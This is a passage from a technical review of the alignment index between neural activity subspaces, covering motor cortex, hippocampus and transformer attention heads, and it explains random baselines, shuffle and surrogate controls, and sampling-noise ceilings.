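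The simulated units looked realistic individually, but all four models had a significantly higher index than the monkeys. This seems strange at first for the pattern generator and the two networks because, in all three, preparatory activity stays in output-null dimensions, where it can change without changing the signal to the muscles. This allows the models to prepare a movement without making it.

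Preparatory activity can be output-null and still overlap with movement activity. Suppose movement activity varies along four axes, and the muscles respond only to activity on axis 1. Preparatory activity varies only along axes 2 and 3, so it doesn't affect the muscles. But the movement subspace also contains axes 2 and 3, so it captures all the preparatory variance and the index is 1. The preparatory subspace lay entirely within the movement subspace in the pattern generator, and partly within it in the recurrent networks.

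The monkeys' preparatory activity avoided nearly all the dimensions of movement activity, including those with no effect on the muscles. This is a stronger property than being output-null, which only requires avoiding the dimensions that drive the muscles. Kaufman and colleagues had shown in 2014 that preparatory activity was output-null, and had taken the preparatory subspace to be part of a larger movement subspace. That interpretation changed when Elsayed and colleagues reanalysed the recordings and found that the two subspaces were nearly perpendicular, as in their own data.

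They also built a simple model with two preparatory dimensions, two movement dimensions, and a switch that passes activity from the first pair to the second just before the movement. The model's index was 0.04, and its preparatory states predicted its movement states well. Because the perpendicular subspaces and the switch were built in, the model shows that the findings are compatible but does not explain how a network of neurons would come to behave this way.

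Five years later, *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* reported that trained networks can produce a low index. The study used ten networks from each of three recurrent classes and prepared every network's movements in two ways. In one, the network received a constant input and settled towards the right starting state. In the other, a feedback controller kept correcting the network's activity, mainly along directions that would affect the coming movement. All three classes had a low index with feedback, as the monkeys did, but with constant input the index was much higher and close to the random baseline.

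The overlap between preparatory and movement activity depends on how the networks approach their starting state. Under constant input, early preparatory activity is a mirror image of the later movement activity, apart from a small constant offset, so both vary along the same directions. The feedback controller quickly removes activity along the directions that matter for movement, which also removes much of the overlap.

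Preparation in these comparisons lasted 500 ms, long enough for both methods to produce the correct reaches. The same network could therefore make the same movements with a high or low index, depending on the input it had received beforehand. So the index depends on a network's inputs as well as its connections, and the 2016 comparison is evidence against the four models as their designers ran them, but not against recurrent networks in general.

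### Preparation without a delay

Perpendicular subspaces also gave researchers a way to look for preparation in movements made without an imposed delay. Such a delay is artificial, and activity during it might reflect the effort of holding still, or a planning stage that the brain skips when a movement must start quickly. But without a delay, movement activity follows preparatory activity so closely that researchers cannot distinguish the two from single neurons.

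Lara, Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex*, trained two monkeys to make the same eight reaches in three situations. In the first, the monkey waited for a go cue as before. In the second, it could reach whenever it liked, but the reward grew the longer it waited, up to 1.2 seconds. In the third, the target slid towards the edge of the screen as soon as it appeared, and the monkey had to catch it. The monkeys reacted to the sliding target in about 200 ms, 40 to 50 ms faster than to the go cue, although they had had no time to prepare.

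The team fitted twelve preparatory and twelve movement dimensions to the delayed reaches alone. In one monkey, the preparatory dimensions captured 80% of the variance during the delay and 3% during movement. The movement dimensions captured 85% during movement and 3% during the delay. The other monkey's figures were similar. The team then projected the activity from the other two situations onto these dimensions. Because the fit had used none of that activity, the method did not guarantee that the preparatory dimensions would be active.

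Preparatory activity occurred before both self-timed reaches and reaches to the sliding target. Before self-timed reaches, it grew as the movement approached, the opposite of what one would expect if it held the movement back. Before reaches to the sliding target, it rose and fell quickly, leading activity in the movement subspace by only 33 ms in one monkey and 42 ms in the other. Shortly before movement, the preparatory patterns for the eight directions were also similar between the delayed and the hurried reaches, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.91 in the two monkeys.

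In 2014, Ames and colleagues had reached an apparently opposite conclusion. In their recordings, when there was no delay, the population's activity never passed through the state it reached during a delay, which suggested that the brain could bypass preparation. Lara and colleagues reply that the two results are compatible. In a hurried reach, movement activity begins roughly 100 ms before preparatory activity ends. Suppose the preparatory coordinate is 2 and the movement coordinate is 0 during a delay. If the preparatory coordinate reaches 2 in a hurried reach when the movement coordinate is already at 3, the full state is (2, 3) and never (2, 0). Someone comparing whole activity vectors would conclude that the brain had skipped the preparatory state, but a projection onto the preparatory subspace would recover it.

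This answers the objection well, but Lara and colleagues say that their results do not prove the activity is preparatory, because nobody could disturb the preparatory subspace alone and see how the reach changed. They also noticed that the time course of activity during the delay changed slightly when they moved the window used for the fit, which means that the preparatory subspace itself drifts a little. *Simultaneous motor preparation and execution in a last-moment reach correction task* and *Uncertainty Shapes Neural Dynamics in Motor Cortex During Reaching* are among the newer studies that still split activity into preparatory and movement subspaces.

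### Partial alignment between movements

Preparation and movement are an extreme case, and other comparisons in motor cortex have given intermediate results. Lalazar, Murray and colleagues (2019), in *Population subspaces reflect movement intention for arm and brain-machine interface control*, compared motor cortex activity in monkeys when they moved a cursor with the arm and when they moved it directly through a brain–machine interface. They found some subspaces specific to arm movement and others shared by both kinds of control. They interpret the shared subspaces as reflecting the intended movement of the cursor.

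In the Pac-Man experiment of Amematsro and colleagues, the required force could be steady, rise or fall slowly, or oscillate at different speeds. The researchers grouped the 11 or 12 force patterns by type and computed the index between groups, using 1,257 neurons from one monkey and 864 from the other. In motor cortex the index varied widely, averaging 0.41 in one monkey (range 0.14 to 0.81) and 0.51 in the other (range 0.33 to 0.81). In the motor units it averaged 0.85 and never fell below 0.75.

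The pattern of high and low values is more informative than the averages. The index was 0.81 in both monkeys for slow oscillations and slow ramps, but only 0.14 and 0.35 for steady forces and fast oscillations. A monkey can follow a slow change by correcting errors as they appear, but a fast oscillation leaves no time for that, so the monkey has to produce the force from memory. Amematsro and colleagues call these ways of controlling force "subskills", and argue that motor cortex reuses dimensions when two tasks need the same subskill. The motor units are a useful control because the commands reaching the muscles stayed in much the same dimensions throughout.

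Earlier work by Gallego and colleagues pointed against this account, reporting alignment above 0.8 across related tasks. Amematsro and colleagues answer that those tasks probably drew on the same subskills, and that their own data contain equally high values where tasks seem likely to share subskills. The explanation is plausible, but its weakness is that the experimenter has to judge which tasks share a subskill. To reduce the risk of misjudgment, Amematsro and colleagues modelled the monkeys' behaviour separately. They found that average neural activity for two force patterns tended to be further apart when a control strategy fitted to one pattern carried over less well to the other.

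### Self, prey and predator in the human hippocampus

The combination of low alignment and a good linear map also appears outside motor cortex. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, recorded 726 neurons from 21 patients who used a joystick to chase fleeing prey around a screen. Some trials had two prey, and the patient chose which to chase. Five patients also had to escape a predator. The hippocampus is best known for neurons that respond to a person's or animal's own location, and the researchers asked whether it tracks the prey and predator in the same dimensions as the patient's own position.

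For each neuron, they estimated how its firing depended on the position of each character on the screen. These position maps took the place of the reaches in the motor-cortex analysis. The neurons did not fall into separate groups for separate characters. The researchers computed the ten-component index between the characters' maps, then fitted a four-dimensional subspace for each character and tested for a linear map between the subspaces:

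| Characters compared | Alignment index | R² of linear map | R² on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| self and chosen prey | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| self and other prey | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| self and predator | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| chosen prey and other prey | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The four index values are almost the same, but the linear map between the two prey is far better than any map involving the patient's own position. The index alone does not reveal this difference. The link between self and others was also much weaker, at least by this measure, than the link between preparation and movement in the monkeys.

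A decoder trained to read position for one character also worked for others, so the separate codes had something in common. Chericoni and colleagues suggest that this lets the brain tell individuals apart while applying what it learns about one to another.

The low index values call for some caution because the position maps were noisy. A separate score measured how similar single neurons' maps were, and it was 0.13 between maps of the patient's own position and maps of the chosen prey's. When the researchers split the data in half and compared maps that should have been identical, the score was still only 0.22. Noise this large can also lower an alignment index, so it may account for part of the apparent separation between characters.

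## Chance alignment: random subspaces and surrogate data

The alignment index between the hippocampal maps of a patient's own position and of the chosen prey was 0.15. Judging whether that is low requires knowing what index unrelated subspaces would have. For the three imaginary neurons, with component variances of 9, 2 and 1, a randomly oriented plane captures two thirds of the variance on average, or 8 of the 12 units. The best plane captures 11, so the average index for unrelated planes is 8/11, or 0.73. In a network layer with thousands of coordinates, a random plane usually captures almost none of the variance. An index of 0.5 is therefore below the chance average for the three neurons and far above it for the layer.

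The chance level depends on whether the analyst draws random directions from the whole activation space or mainly from the part that the activity occupies. The two baselines can differ by a factor of 20 or more.

### Every direction equally likely

The uniform baseline is the average index when B's subspace could point anywhere, with every direction equally likely. Write d for the number of units, whether neurons or layer coordinates. The variance captured is a weighted sum of A's eigenvalues, and the weights always add up to k. A uniform draw favours none of the d eigenvectors, so each weight is k/d on average. The subspace then captures k/d of A's total variance, and dividing by the largest possible amount gives

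uniform baseline = (k/d) × (λ₁ + … + λ_d) / (λ₁ + … + λₖ)

*The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* (2022) derives the same k/d as an approximation, by drawing one random direction at a time. The first direction has, on average, k/d of its squared length inside a fixed k-dimensional subspace. The next must be perpendicular to the first, and the paper takes its average to be k/(d − 1), treating the difference from k/d as negligible. The second average is in fact exactly k/d. The overlaps of d perpendicular directions sum to k, and the first accounts for k/d on average, which leaves k − k/d to share among the remaining d − 1 dimensions, or k/d each.

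The baseline shrinks quickly as d grows. Suppose k is 10 and A's top ten components hold 90% of its variance. The uniform baseline is then 0.09 for 127 neurons, the number recorded from one of the reaching monkeys, and below 0.003 for the 4,096 coordinates of a Llama 3 layer.

Uniformly random subspaces are easy to generate because a vector of independent Gaussian random numbers is equally likely to point in any direction. *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1* took the singular vectors of a square matrix of such numbers and kept one for each dimension of the subspace. The study generated ten random subspaces for each part of sleep activity, and used them to compare predictions from parts with different numbers of dimensions.

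### Drawing directions where the activity is

Both subspaces in an alignment index come from the activity of one population, so they are never arbitrary. If that population's activity varies along only 100 of 1,000 dimensions, the leading components of every data set from it lie within those 100. The subspaces for two conditions will then overlap far more than subspaces drawn uniformly from all 1,000 dimensions, even if the conditions have nothing else in common.

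Elsayed and colleagues therefore estimated a covariance matrix from all times in the task and drew their random subspaces according to it. Such a covariance-matched baseline takes five steps:

1. Estimate a covariance matrix S from the pooled data.
2. Fill a matrix G, with d rows and k columns, with independent Gaussian random numbers.
3. Multiply G by the square root of S, the matrix that gives S when multiplied by itself. Each column is now a random vector with covariance S, so it tends to point where the activity varies most.
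4. Make the columns perpendicular and of length 1, and use them as D.
5. Compute the index, and repeat with new random numbers.

Chericoni and colleagues used 1,000 random ten-dimensional subspaces for the hippocampus, and Elsayed and colleagues used 10,000 for motor cortex. Chericoni and colleagues replaced one agent's components with random directions and recomputed the index, while Elsayed and colleagues drew ten random preparatory dimensions and ten random movement dimensions. Elsayed and colleagues describe the exact sampling method, and how variance enters the index for these pairs, only in a supplement. The worked example below shows that such details can matter a great deal.

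### How far apart the two baselines are

When k = 1 and the random draws have the same covariance matrix C as data set A, the gap between the baselines has a simple form. Let z be a Gaussian random vector with covariance C. Scaled to length 1, it captures zᵀCz / zᵀz of A's variance. The numerator averages λ₁² + λ₂² + … and the denominator averages λ₁ + λ₂ + …, so when many dimensions contribute,

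matched baseline ≈ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …) / [λ₁ (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)]

The uniform baseline for k = 1 is (λ₁ + λ₂ + …) / (dλ₁). Dividing one by the other gives

matched baseline / uniform baseline ≈ d (λ₁² + λ₂² + …) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² = d / PR

where PR is the participation ratio, the effective number of dimensions. If activity fills the space evenly, PR equals d and the baselines agree. If 1,000 units have an effective dimensionality of 20, the matched baseline is about 50 times higher.

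Suppose a population of 1,000 units has a variance of 9 along ten directions, 1 along ninety others, and 0 along the rest. The total variance is 180, the sum of squared eigenvalues is 900, and the participation ratio is 36. For k = 1, the uniform baseline is 180/9,000, or 0.02, and the formula gives a matched baseline of 5/9, or 0.56. The true average is slightly lower, about 0.54, because the formula divides one average by another instead of averaging the ratio.

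With k = 10, the uniform baseline is still 0.02, but the matched baseline falls to about 0.45. Ten vectors drawn from the same covariance tend to overlap along the high-variance directions. Making them perpendicular removes this overlap, which shifts the later vectors towards directions with less variance.

| Random comparison | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A's variance in uniform random directions | 0.02 | 0.02 |
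| A's variance in covariance-matched directions | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Mean squared cosine between two covariance-matched sets | 0.03 | 0.19 |

An observed index of 0.3 with k = 10 would be far above the first baseline, where nearly all uniform draws fall between 0.015 and 0.025, and far below the second, where draws vary by only about 0.03 around their average. If the analyst instead draws both sets at random and compares them by angles alone, without weighting by A's variance (bottom row), 0.3 would again count as above chance, even though those draws also follow the data's covariance. Readers therefore can't tell which baseline a paper used from the words "random subspaces" in its methods section.

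The uniform baseline also depends on how many silent units are included. If the analyst leaves out 900 silent units, d falls from 1,000 to 100 and the uniform baseline rises from 0.02 to 0.2. The matched baseline does not change, because its random draws have no component along those dimensions.

### Above one baseline and below the other

Both baselines are legitimate, but they serve different purposes. An index above the uniform baseline means that B's main directions capture more of A's activity than directions chosen without looking at the data. This is weak evidence of a relationship between A and B, because almost any two conditions recorded from one population will exceed this baseline. The matched baseline is needed to test whether the two conditions' directions overlap more or less than expected, given the directions in which the population is active at all.

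Alignment in the hippocampal recordings falls between the two baselines. The top ten components of the maps for the patient's own position captured 12.4% of the variance in the maps for the chosen prey, while ten uniform random directions among 726 neurons would capture 10/726, or 1.4%. But the index was lower than for random subspaces drawn from the pooled covariance (p < 0.001). Chericoni and colleagues also made position maps for where patients were looking, from 152 neurons. The top ten components for the patient's own position captured 17.2% of the variance in these gaze maps, compared with 6.6% for uniform directions. The index was 0.24, again below the covariance-matched baseline (p < 0.001).

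Chericoni and colleagues describe these subspaces as "semi-orthogonal", partly because the index was greater than zero. But even unrelated directions score above zero, so zero is not a useful reference point. Their matched comparison is much better evidence that the codes are separate. The excess over the uniform baseline is less informative. Every map was built from the same spikes, and a pursuer is often close to its prey, so the maps would resemble each other somewhat anyway.

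### Attention heads and the uniform baseline

Work on language models has also used the uniform baseline. In *Flag Varieties*, Xiao, Sui and Ruan (2026) compared attention heads, the parallel parts of a transformer layer that determine which other tokens each token draws information from. Each head's query matrix projects the residual stream onto a small number of directions, 64 in the models they studied. For every pair of heads in a layer, they computed the mean squared cosine of the principal angles between the two sets of directions, then averaged over the pairs. This is the alignment index in the special case where variance is spread evenly, and it can be computed from the network's weights alone.

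For uniform random subspaces the expected overlap is 64/d. The measured values were well above it:

| Model | Units in residual stream | Uniform baseline | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 768 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| GPT-2 small, trained | 768 | 0.083 | 0.188 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, trained | 2,048 | 0.031 | 0.100 |

The overlap exceeded the baseline in every layer of both trained models, and in GPT-2 it rose from about 0.149 in the first layer to 0.234 in the last. The untrained network's random weights behaved like uniform draws, as expected, which supports the calculation. Xiao and colleagues conclude that training produced the excess overlap. They suggest that the excess reflects redundancy between heads, and show in a simplified model that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours identical heads.

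Training produced the excess overlap, but redundancy is only one possible explanation. Residual-stream activity is concentrated in some directions, and training adjusts query weights in response to that activity, so heads with different functions may still tend to use the same part of the space. A mild preference would be enough to produce the measured overlap. If all the heads in GPT-2 drew their 64 directions at random from a common set of 340 dimensions, the expected overlap would be 64/340, or 0.188, which matches the measured average. For Llama, the common set would have 640 dimensions. A baseline matched to the covariance of the residual stream could show how much of the overlap this preference explains.

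The average also doesn't show how the overlap is distributed across pairs of heads, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-2 has twelve heads per layer, which make 66 pairs. If the two subspaces were identical in eight pairs and overlapped at chance level in the other 58, the average would be about 0.19, roughly the same as if every pair overlapped moderately.

Their main theorem also matters for baselines. The number of dimensions two subspaces share is the only property of the pair that every invertible linear map preserves, including maps that stretch some axes. Rotations preserve squared cosines, but stretching can change them. A baseline that treats every direction as equally likely has the same limitation, because stretching an axis makes some directions more likely than others. Covariance-matched draws stretch along with the data, so rescaling a neuron does not change which activity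 patterns they favour, although rescaling can still change the index.

### What goes into the pooled covariance

Suppose A varies equally along 20 directions, and B varies just as strongly along 20 others, all perpendicular to A's. The pooled covariance covers all 40 directions evenly. A random subspace drawn from it has half its weight among A's directions, so the matched baseline is 0.5, whereas the actual index is 0. If B had varied along the same 20 directions as A, the baseline and the actual index would both be 1. The matched baseline therefore depends on the relationship that the analyst wants to measure, and a value of 0.5 means something different in each data set.

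Unequal strength distorts the baseline further. If B's variance along each of its directions is nine times A's, then on average a tenth of a random direction's squared length lies along A's directions. The baseline for A's variance falls to 0.1, and the baseline for the reverse comparison rises to 0.9. An analyst can avoid this by scaling both data sets to the same total variance before pooling them. Chericoni and colleagues scaled every neuron to a variance of 1 within each set of maps, so neither set dominated. Elsayed and colleagues pooled all times in the task, and movement activity was stronger than preparatory activity. When random draws replace the movement components, this imbalance would lower the chance value for preparatory variance, which makes it harder for real data to fall below chance.

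Reducing the data to their top components before drawing the random vectors can also give a misleading baseline. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* (2020), a study of monkeys accepting or refusing offers of juice, compared the directions that encoded the offer and the choice with random vectors biased towards the space the data occupied. The study did not reduce the data first, because drawing the vectors from a much smaller space would have made chance matches look too common. The top components kept for a separate analysis held only 45% of the variance in one monkey and 32% in the other.

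In the 1,000-unit example, if the analyst first keeps only the ten directions with a variance of 9, every random draw captures the maximum possible variance and the matched baseline is 1. Almost any measured index would then look significantly low.

### One tail or two

A set of random draws gives a distribution of chance values, and the p-value is the share of those values at least as extreme as the observed index. Chericoni and colleagues counted the draws with an index below the observed one, which tests only for separation. Elsayed and colleagues also used a one-tailed test.

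A one-tailed test is fair if the researcher predicted the direction before seeing the result. A researcher who would have been equally interested in unusually high alignment should count both tails, usually by doubling the smaller tail probability. Elsayed and colleagues could plausibly have found either result, so a two-tailed test would have been safer, although at P < 0.001 it would hardly have changed their conclusion.

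The number of draws limits how small a p-value can be. If none of 1,000 draws is as low as the observed index, a common rule counts the observed value as one more draw and reports p = 1/1,001. A small p-value does not imply a large separation. In the 1,000-unit example with k = 10, an index of 0.35 would be significantly below the matched baseline, even though B's directions would still capture over a third of the maximum variance that any ten directions could capture.

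Terms also vary. In the brain–computer interface study by Gontier and colleagues, the "chance alignment level" is the alignment between samples of one condition, which is a ceiling rather than a floor.

### Shuffling labels

Random subspaces do not reflect the fact that components are estimated from a limited number of noisy trials. Shuffling the labels on real trials keeps that noise. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* (2021) found that the activity after a sound stops occupies nearly separate subspaces for different sounds. To check whether the large number of dimensions could explain the low overlap, the researchers took each pair of sounds, randomly reassigned the trials between them, averaged the trials again and recomputed the overlap. The p-value was the share of shuffles with a lower overlap than the real data. They used a separate control for trial-to-trial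 variability.

Shuffling the labels tests whether they matter, and the baseline overlap it gives can be very high. Suppose one sound drives activity along axis 1 and the other along axis 2, with 50 trials each. After a shuffle, each group contains about 25 trials of each sound, so both averages follow the same mixture of axes 1 and 2, and the two groups occupy the same subspace apart from noise. A real overlap below the shuffled values shows that the two sounds evoke different activity, but not that their subspaces are further apart than random ones. Sounds whose subspaces overlap moderately could pass this test as easily as sounds whose subspaces are perpendicular.

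Shuffling the neurons' labels has nearly the opposite effect. *Rapid Online Corrections for Proprioceptive and Visual Perturbations Recruit Similar Circuits* (2024) split the trials of one condition into two groups, randomly reassigned the neurons in one of them, and recomputed the overlap. Both groups keep their dimensionality, but the correspondence between their neurons is gone. The study measured overlap with a symmetric formula:

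overlap = tr(C₁C₂) / (‖C₁‖ ‖C₂‖)

where C₁ and C₂ are the two covariance matrices and ‖C‖ is the square root of the sum of C's squared entries. If one data set is rotated at random, the average overlap is √(PR₁ × PR₂) / d, so this measure has a uniform baseline too. For two data sets like the 1,000-unit example it is 36/1,000.

Shuffling neurons can give a much higher alignment baseline than a uniformly random rotation. If all neurons tend to rise and fall together, the direction of this shared activity gives every neuron about the same weight, so reordering them leaves it almost unchanged. The two subspaces therefore still overlap along that direction, for a reason that has little to do with the conditions being compared.

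*Condition-Dependent Neural Dimensions Progressively Shift during Reach to Grasp* (2018) used both kinds of reference value with the same formula. The researchers tested whether the dimensions that distinguish 24 movements change as a movement unfolds. They simulated data sets of 24 points from a Gaussian distribution with the covariance observed across all times. They then compared all 4,950 pairs of 100 such data sets and took the 5th percentile of the overlaps as the lowest value to expect if the dimensions never changed. To find the overlap expected with no relationship, they permuted the dimensions at random. With both values, an intermediate result can count as a gradual shift instead of being classed as "the same" or "different".

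### Surrogate data with the same simple statistics

In neural recordings, firing rates change smoothly over time, neurons correlate with one another, and similar conditions produce similar responses. These regularities could produce population structure without any special coordination. An ordinary shuffle may destroy several of them at once, so real data can show more structure than shuffled data merely because firing rates change smoothly.

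Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham, who had both worked on the 2016 motor-cortex study, proposed a stricter control in 2017. Their method generates surrogate data, artificial recordings that match chosen statistics of the real ones but are otherwise random. In an editorial on the method, *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits*, Li describes the data as a three-way table of neurons, times and conditions. The surrogates match the correlations along each of these three dimensions.

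The version called tensor maximum entropy uses the most random distribution that has the required averages and covariances. The analyst computes three covariance matrices, across neurons, across times and across conditions, and finds the eigenvectors of each. Every combination of a neuron eigenvector, a time eigenvector and a condition eigenvector defines one pattern over the whole table. A surrogate data set is the average activity plus the sum of all these patterns, each multiplied by an independent Gaussian random number with variance

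v = 1 / (aᵢ + bⱼ + cₗ)

The method sets the constants a, b and c, which correspond to the neuron, time and condition eigenvectors, so that on average all three covariance matrices match those of the real data.

One prominent use of surrogate data was to test the finding that population activity in motor cortex rotates through activation space during a reach. Smooth activity in correlated neurons might look like rotation by accident, so researchers fit rotations to the real data and to many surrogates with the same smoothness and correlations. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech*, which applied this control to people speaking words, explains that if the real activity is coordinated beyond these simple correlations, the measure should be stronger in the real data than in the surrogates. A positive result shows that the matched statistics don't fully explain the rotation,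 but it doesn't show what the extra coordination is for.

The same surrogates would suit an alignment index between two periods of a task. They use the same neuron eigenvectors at every time, so averaged over many surrogates, the directions would not change systematically between preparation and movement. Any single surrogate would still show some misalignment because it contains few conditions. With eight reach directions, subtracting their mean leaves at most seven independent patterns at each moment. An index well below the surrogate values would mean that the population's directions change more over time than its correlations, its smoothness and the small number of conditions can explain. Covariance-matched random subspaces don't account for smoothness or the number of conditions.

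Researchers also use the surrogates to set a baseline that a high similarity should exceed. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* (2023) compared animals whose recordings came from different neurons by first finding the combinations of signals that matched best between them. A procedure that searches for the best match will find some similarity in almost any smooth signals. The study therefore ran the same procedure on tensor-maximum-entropy surrogates and on real activity from randomly selected windows in different conditions and stages of the task.

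Whether structure in neural data is significant relative to surrogates can depend on how many neurons the researchers recorded. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* tested for rotations against 1,000 surrogates and found them significant in the full neural population. When the researchers reduced the number of neurons to match the number of muscle or movement signals, the rotations were no longer significant. The underlying brain activity was the same in both tests, so a non-significant result in a small sample is weak evidence that the structure is absent.

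## How high the index can go: noise, sample size and split halves

A random baseline gives the alignment to expect from unrelated subspaces. An analyst also needs the same-subspace ceiling, which is the index between two samples of the same condition, because this is usually below 1. If the ceiling is 0.6, an index of 0.55 between two conditions is close to the highest value the recordings could have given.

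### Why identical conditions score below 1

Suppose A and B are two batches of trials from one condition, and each neuron has the same underlying firing rates in both. Amematsro and colleagues point out that the batches will still have slightly different principal components, because each contains a limited number of noisy trials. A's components capture the most variance possible in A, so B's components capture a little less of A's variance.

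The size of the error depends on the gaps between eigenvalues. With T independent samples, and T large, the i-th estimated component tilts towards the true direction of the j-th by an angle whose squared sine averages about

λᵢλⱼ / (T (λᵢ − λⱼ)²)

Sampling error rotates components with close eigenvalues the most. With twenty samples from the three imaginary neurons, whose component variances are 9, 2 and 1, the estimated second component typically tilts about 18° towards the third, while the first tilts only about 5° towards it.

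These rotations affect principal angles more than they affect the index, because swapping two directions with similar variance loses little variance. The average loss from each pair is the squared sine times the difference in variance, or λᵢλⱼ / (T(λᵢ − λⱼ)). Only tilts out of the top k dimensions count, so let L be the sum of these losses over all pairs with i among the top k and j outside them, and let S be the sum of the top k eigenvalues. B's components then capture about S − L of A's variance. A's own components fit A's noise as well as its signal, so they capture about S + L, and

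same-subspace ceiling ≈ (S − L) / (S + L)

For the three neurons with k = 2 and twenty samples, the ceiling is 0.97. Larger populations have many more directions for the components to tilt into. In the earlier 1,000-unit example, activity had a variance of 9 along ten directions and 1 along ninety others. With k = 10, a version of the calculation that stays accurate with fewer samples gives these ceilings:

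| Independent samples in each data set | Same-subspace ceiling |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.81 |
| 200 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 |

When two subspaces are identical, doubling the number of samples roughly halves the gap between the index and 1, so splitting a data set in half underestimates the ceiling for the full data. For example, if each condition has 200 samples, two halves of one condition have 100 samples each and might give an index of 0.81, while two full conditions with identical subspaces would give 0.90. An analyst who used 0.81 as the ceiling would miss a real drop from 0.90 to 0.82. Using 100 samples in every comparison avoids this error.

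Keeping too many components also lowers the ceiling. If k were 20 in the example, the last ten components would mostly reflect noise and differ from batch to batch, and the ceiling for 100 samples would fall to about three quarters. In *Hybrid dedicated and distributed coding in PMd/M1*, a study of movements with either arm, the researchers looked for the number of components that best reconstructed held-out data. It was between three and five, depending on the stage of the task, and they used four.

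### Measuring the ceiling in recordings

*Rule-based modulation of a sensorimotor transformation across cortical areas* compared activity after a touch between trials where the animal responded and trials where it correctly withheld a response under a different rule. The researchers randomly divided the response trials into equal reference and control groups. They took the top three components from the reference group and projected both the control trials and the withheld-response trials onto them. Errors in the reference components therefore affected both comparisons equally. The number of trials in each projected group still matters, because an average over fewer trials is noisier and has more variance outside any fixed subspace.

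Gontier and colleagues used a different control analysis in their study of people steering a cursor through a brain–computer interface. They compared three conditions, which were correct control, error (the cursor moving away from its target) and pre-error (the 200 ms before an error began). For each pair of conditions in each recording session, they joined the two data sets, cut the combined data into 40 chunks of equal size, divided the chunks equally between two new data sets, and computed the alignment index between these.

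Splitting the data by chunks matters because the interface counted spikes every 20 ms and smoothed the counts with a 440 ms filter, which made neighbouring samples nearly identical. If the researchers had assigned single samples to the halves at random, each half would have contained near-copies of the other's samples and the ceiling would have been too high.

The paper shows the index values as box plots and lists p-values for whether the index was below the control:

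| Participant | Correct and error | Correct and pre-error | Error and pre-error |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | < 0.001 | 0.002 | < 0.001 |
| P2 | 0.015 | < 0.001 | 0.222 |
| P3 | 0.065 | 0.138 | 0.474 |
| P4 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.428 |

This "chance alignment level" is a ceiling, so an index below it means only that two kinds of activity are less alike than two random halves of the same mixture. An index below a random-subspace baseline, like the one Elsayed and colleagues reported, is much stronger evidence of separation. In the 1,000-unit example with 100 samples, an index of 0.7 would be below the ceiling of 0.81 but far above the covariance-matched baseline of 0.45.

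The control may also be slightly too high. Each half contains samples from both conditions, so any difference between the condition means adds variance along the same direction in both halves. The comparison between conditions excludes this variance because each condition is centred on its own mean. Suppose the two conditions in the 1,000-unit example have identical subspaces and 100 samples each, but their means differ by three standard deviations along one of the ten main directions. The index between them is still about 0.81, but the joined-and-split control rises to about 0.84.

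Unequal amounts of data have a similar effect. The researchers kept recordings in which errors made up at least 30% of the time (25% for P4). With a 70:30 split, the shortfall due to noise is about a fifth larger than with two equal halves. The cursor also moved in a narrower range of directions during errors. If error activity used some of the dimensions of correct control and no others, the index averaged over both directions of comparison would still fall.

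None of this is likely to explain the very small p-values, but the comparison between error and pre-error activity is harder to interpret. Gontier and colleagues take the lack of a significant difference in three participants as a sign that the activity was similar, and suggest that participants may have anticipated their errors. But a non-significant result can also come from too little data, and P3 had no significant difference in any comparison. A more direct test would be whether the gap below the ceiling is smaller between error and pre-error activity than between correct and pre-error activity. Their finding that activity had already become lower-dimensional before the error began in all four participants is better support.

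### Correcting the index itself

Instead of reporting a separate ceiling, an analyst can build it into the index. Amematsro and colleagues divided the trials of each condition into two groups and averaged each group separately. Call the two versions of condition A A₁ and A₂, and those of condition B B₁ and B₂. Their corrected index is

½ [ mean AI(A, B) / mean AI(A₁, A₂) + mean AI(B, A) / mean AI(B₁, B₂) ]

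where AI is the ordinary alignment index. The means between conditions cover all four pairings of a version of A with a version of B, and the means within a condition cover both directions. If the index is 0.60 between conditions and 0.81 within each, the corrected value is 0.74. Every comparison uses half the trials, so the noise in the numerator and the denominator is similar.

Amematsro and colleagues say the bias is usually quite small. That is plausible for their recordings, because they kept only neurons with well-estimated firing rates. On average, a neuron's firing-rate range was 32 times its standard error in one monkey and 13 times in the other. The index could have a much lower ceiling in a study based on short stretches of single-trial activity.

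*Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1* corrected the denominator instead. The researchers divided waking activity into two parts, computed waking components E from one part and a covariance matrix C from the other, and took components D from non-REM sleep. Their index is

tr(DᵀCD) / tr(EᵀCE)

Neither set of components was fitted to the data in C, so the comparison is no longer biased toward the waking components. They also no longer capture the maximum possible variance, so the index can exceed 1.

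The index exceeds 1 most easily when D comes from more data than E. Suppose the true subspaces in the 1,000-unit example are identical, but the analyst estimates D from 1,000 samples and E from 100. D then captures about 89 units of variance and E about 81, so the index is 1.10 only because D is the better estimate of their common subspace. The mouse study found that components from non-REM sleep were more reliable than waking ones when tested on other blocks of the same recording. Analysts should leave values above 1 in the average, since capping them at 1 would bias the result downwards.

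The study gives two conflicting values for the alignment between waking and sleep: 0.62 in the main text and 0.91 in a figure caption, both with a standard error of 0.01 across 26 recordings. The sleep components would capture waking activity almost as well as waking components do if the value is 0.91, but would capture more than a third less if it is 0.62. Either value is compatible with the study's statement that the structure mostly persists.

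Overfitting can also look like an effect of learning. If an analyst computes components from the trials before learning and then projects the same trials onto them, those trials will fit better than later ones even if nothing has changed. *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands* used cross-validated baseline trials to avoid this.

### How noise can raise the index

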